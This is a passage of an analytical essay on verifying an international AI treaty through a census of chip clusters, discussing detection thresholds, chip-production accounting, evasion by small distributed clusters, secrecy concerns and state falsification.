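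Countries would have to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains how. Each government would require owners to report their clusters and would check the reports against chip distributors' sales and financial records. It could interview technicians who build data centres, and it could use the police to investigate suspected smuggling. International inspectors would oversee the work. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

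The threshold is low because the proposed limits on training are low. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A census to support today's laws could use a much higher threshold. At 40% utilisation, doing 10^25 FLOP in a year takes about 800 chips, and doing 10^26 takes about 8,000.

Small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. The notes to Article V say that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably locate those with around 10,000. They describe detection as uncertain for clusters of 1,000 and likely to be difficult below 100. A census for the American threshold would therefore mostly cover sites that governments could probably find themselves, but one for the European threshold would depend more on honest declarations.

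The notes also suggest staged deadlines. Owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents might have ten days to declare them, and owners of more than 10,000 another 30 days. This would give inspectors time to expand their work, but it would also give the smaller owners, who can hide most easily, the most time to do so.

Production records offer a check on the total number of chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, according to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes similar monitoring, in which chipmakers would report their output and sales to an international registry, and inspectors would compare the reports with factory logs, customs papers and large buyers' purchase records. Epoch AI's *Introducing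 the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a rougher outside estimate of the chips that the largest American cloud companies and Chinese customers own.

The calculation resembles a nuclear material balance. If records show that a country received a million chips, owners declare 930,000, and another 40,000 have broken or been exported, 30,000 are unaccounted for. That is 3% of the total but enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

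Some of the missing chips might be in clusters too small to declare. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how someone could get around the original definition by collecting thousands of chips in small groups, each under the limit, and training one model across all of them over the internet. The revised definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The institute estimates that with this change such a scheme would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites, but the estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates to scales nobody has yet tried.

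### Secrecy, cost and concealment

Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information. A census would require less of it than inspecting training runs, because owners would declare the location and number of their chips but could keep their models and data private. Still, a government may not want rivals to have a list of its most important computing sites. The notes to Article V give it reason for concern, since they say that concentrating chips would make them easier to destroy if a country kept violating the treaty. A census that left chips where they were and gave only approximate locations would be easier to accept.

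Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the full agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end America's technological lead, but argue that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. This will persuade only people who share their view of the danger, and it supports the ban more than the census. Most of these losses come from stopping development, and a census of clusters above 800 chips would exempt most universities and small companies.

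Registration could also lead some owners to hide their chips. The University of Cambridge reports that researchers who favour a chip registry warn of a black market in untraceable "ghost chips". They suggest giving every chip a unique identifier, which would help with new chips but not with those already smuggled. Declaring smuggled chips would mean admitting to having them, so a census would probably have to promise their owners some protection. The United States might find that hard to accept after years of trying to keep the chips out of China.

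The most serious difficulty is a government that falsifies its own census, because the police and officials who are supposed to find undeclared clusters would be helping to hide them. MIRI proposes letting the United States and China gather their own intelligence, demand inspections of suspicious sites and offer safety to whistleblowers from any country. It argues that training across tens of thousands of small sites would need so many technicians that someone would probably reveal it.

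That is a good argument against a scattered operation, but a state could put 30,000 chips in one guarded building with a few hundred carefully chosen staff. Another country would have to suspect the building and be willing to demand an inspection. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention demanded one in that treaty's first 25 years.
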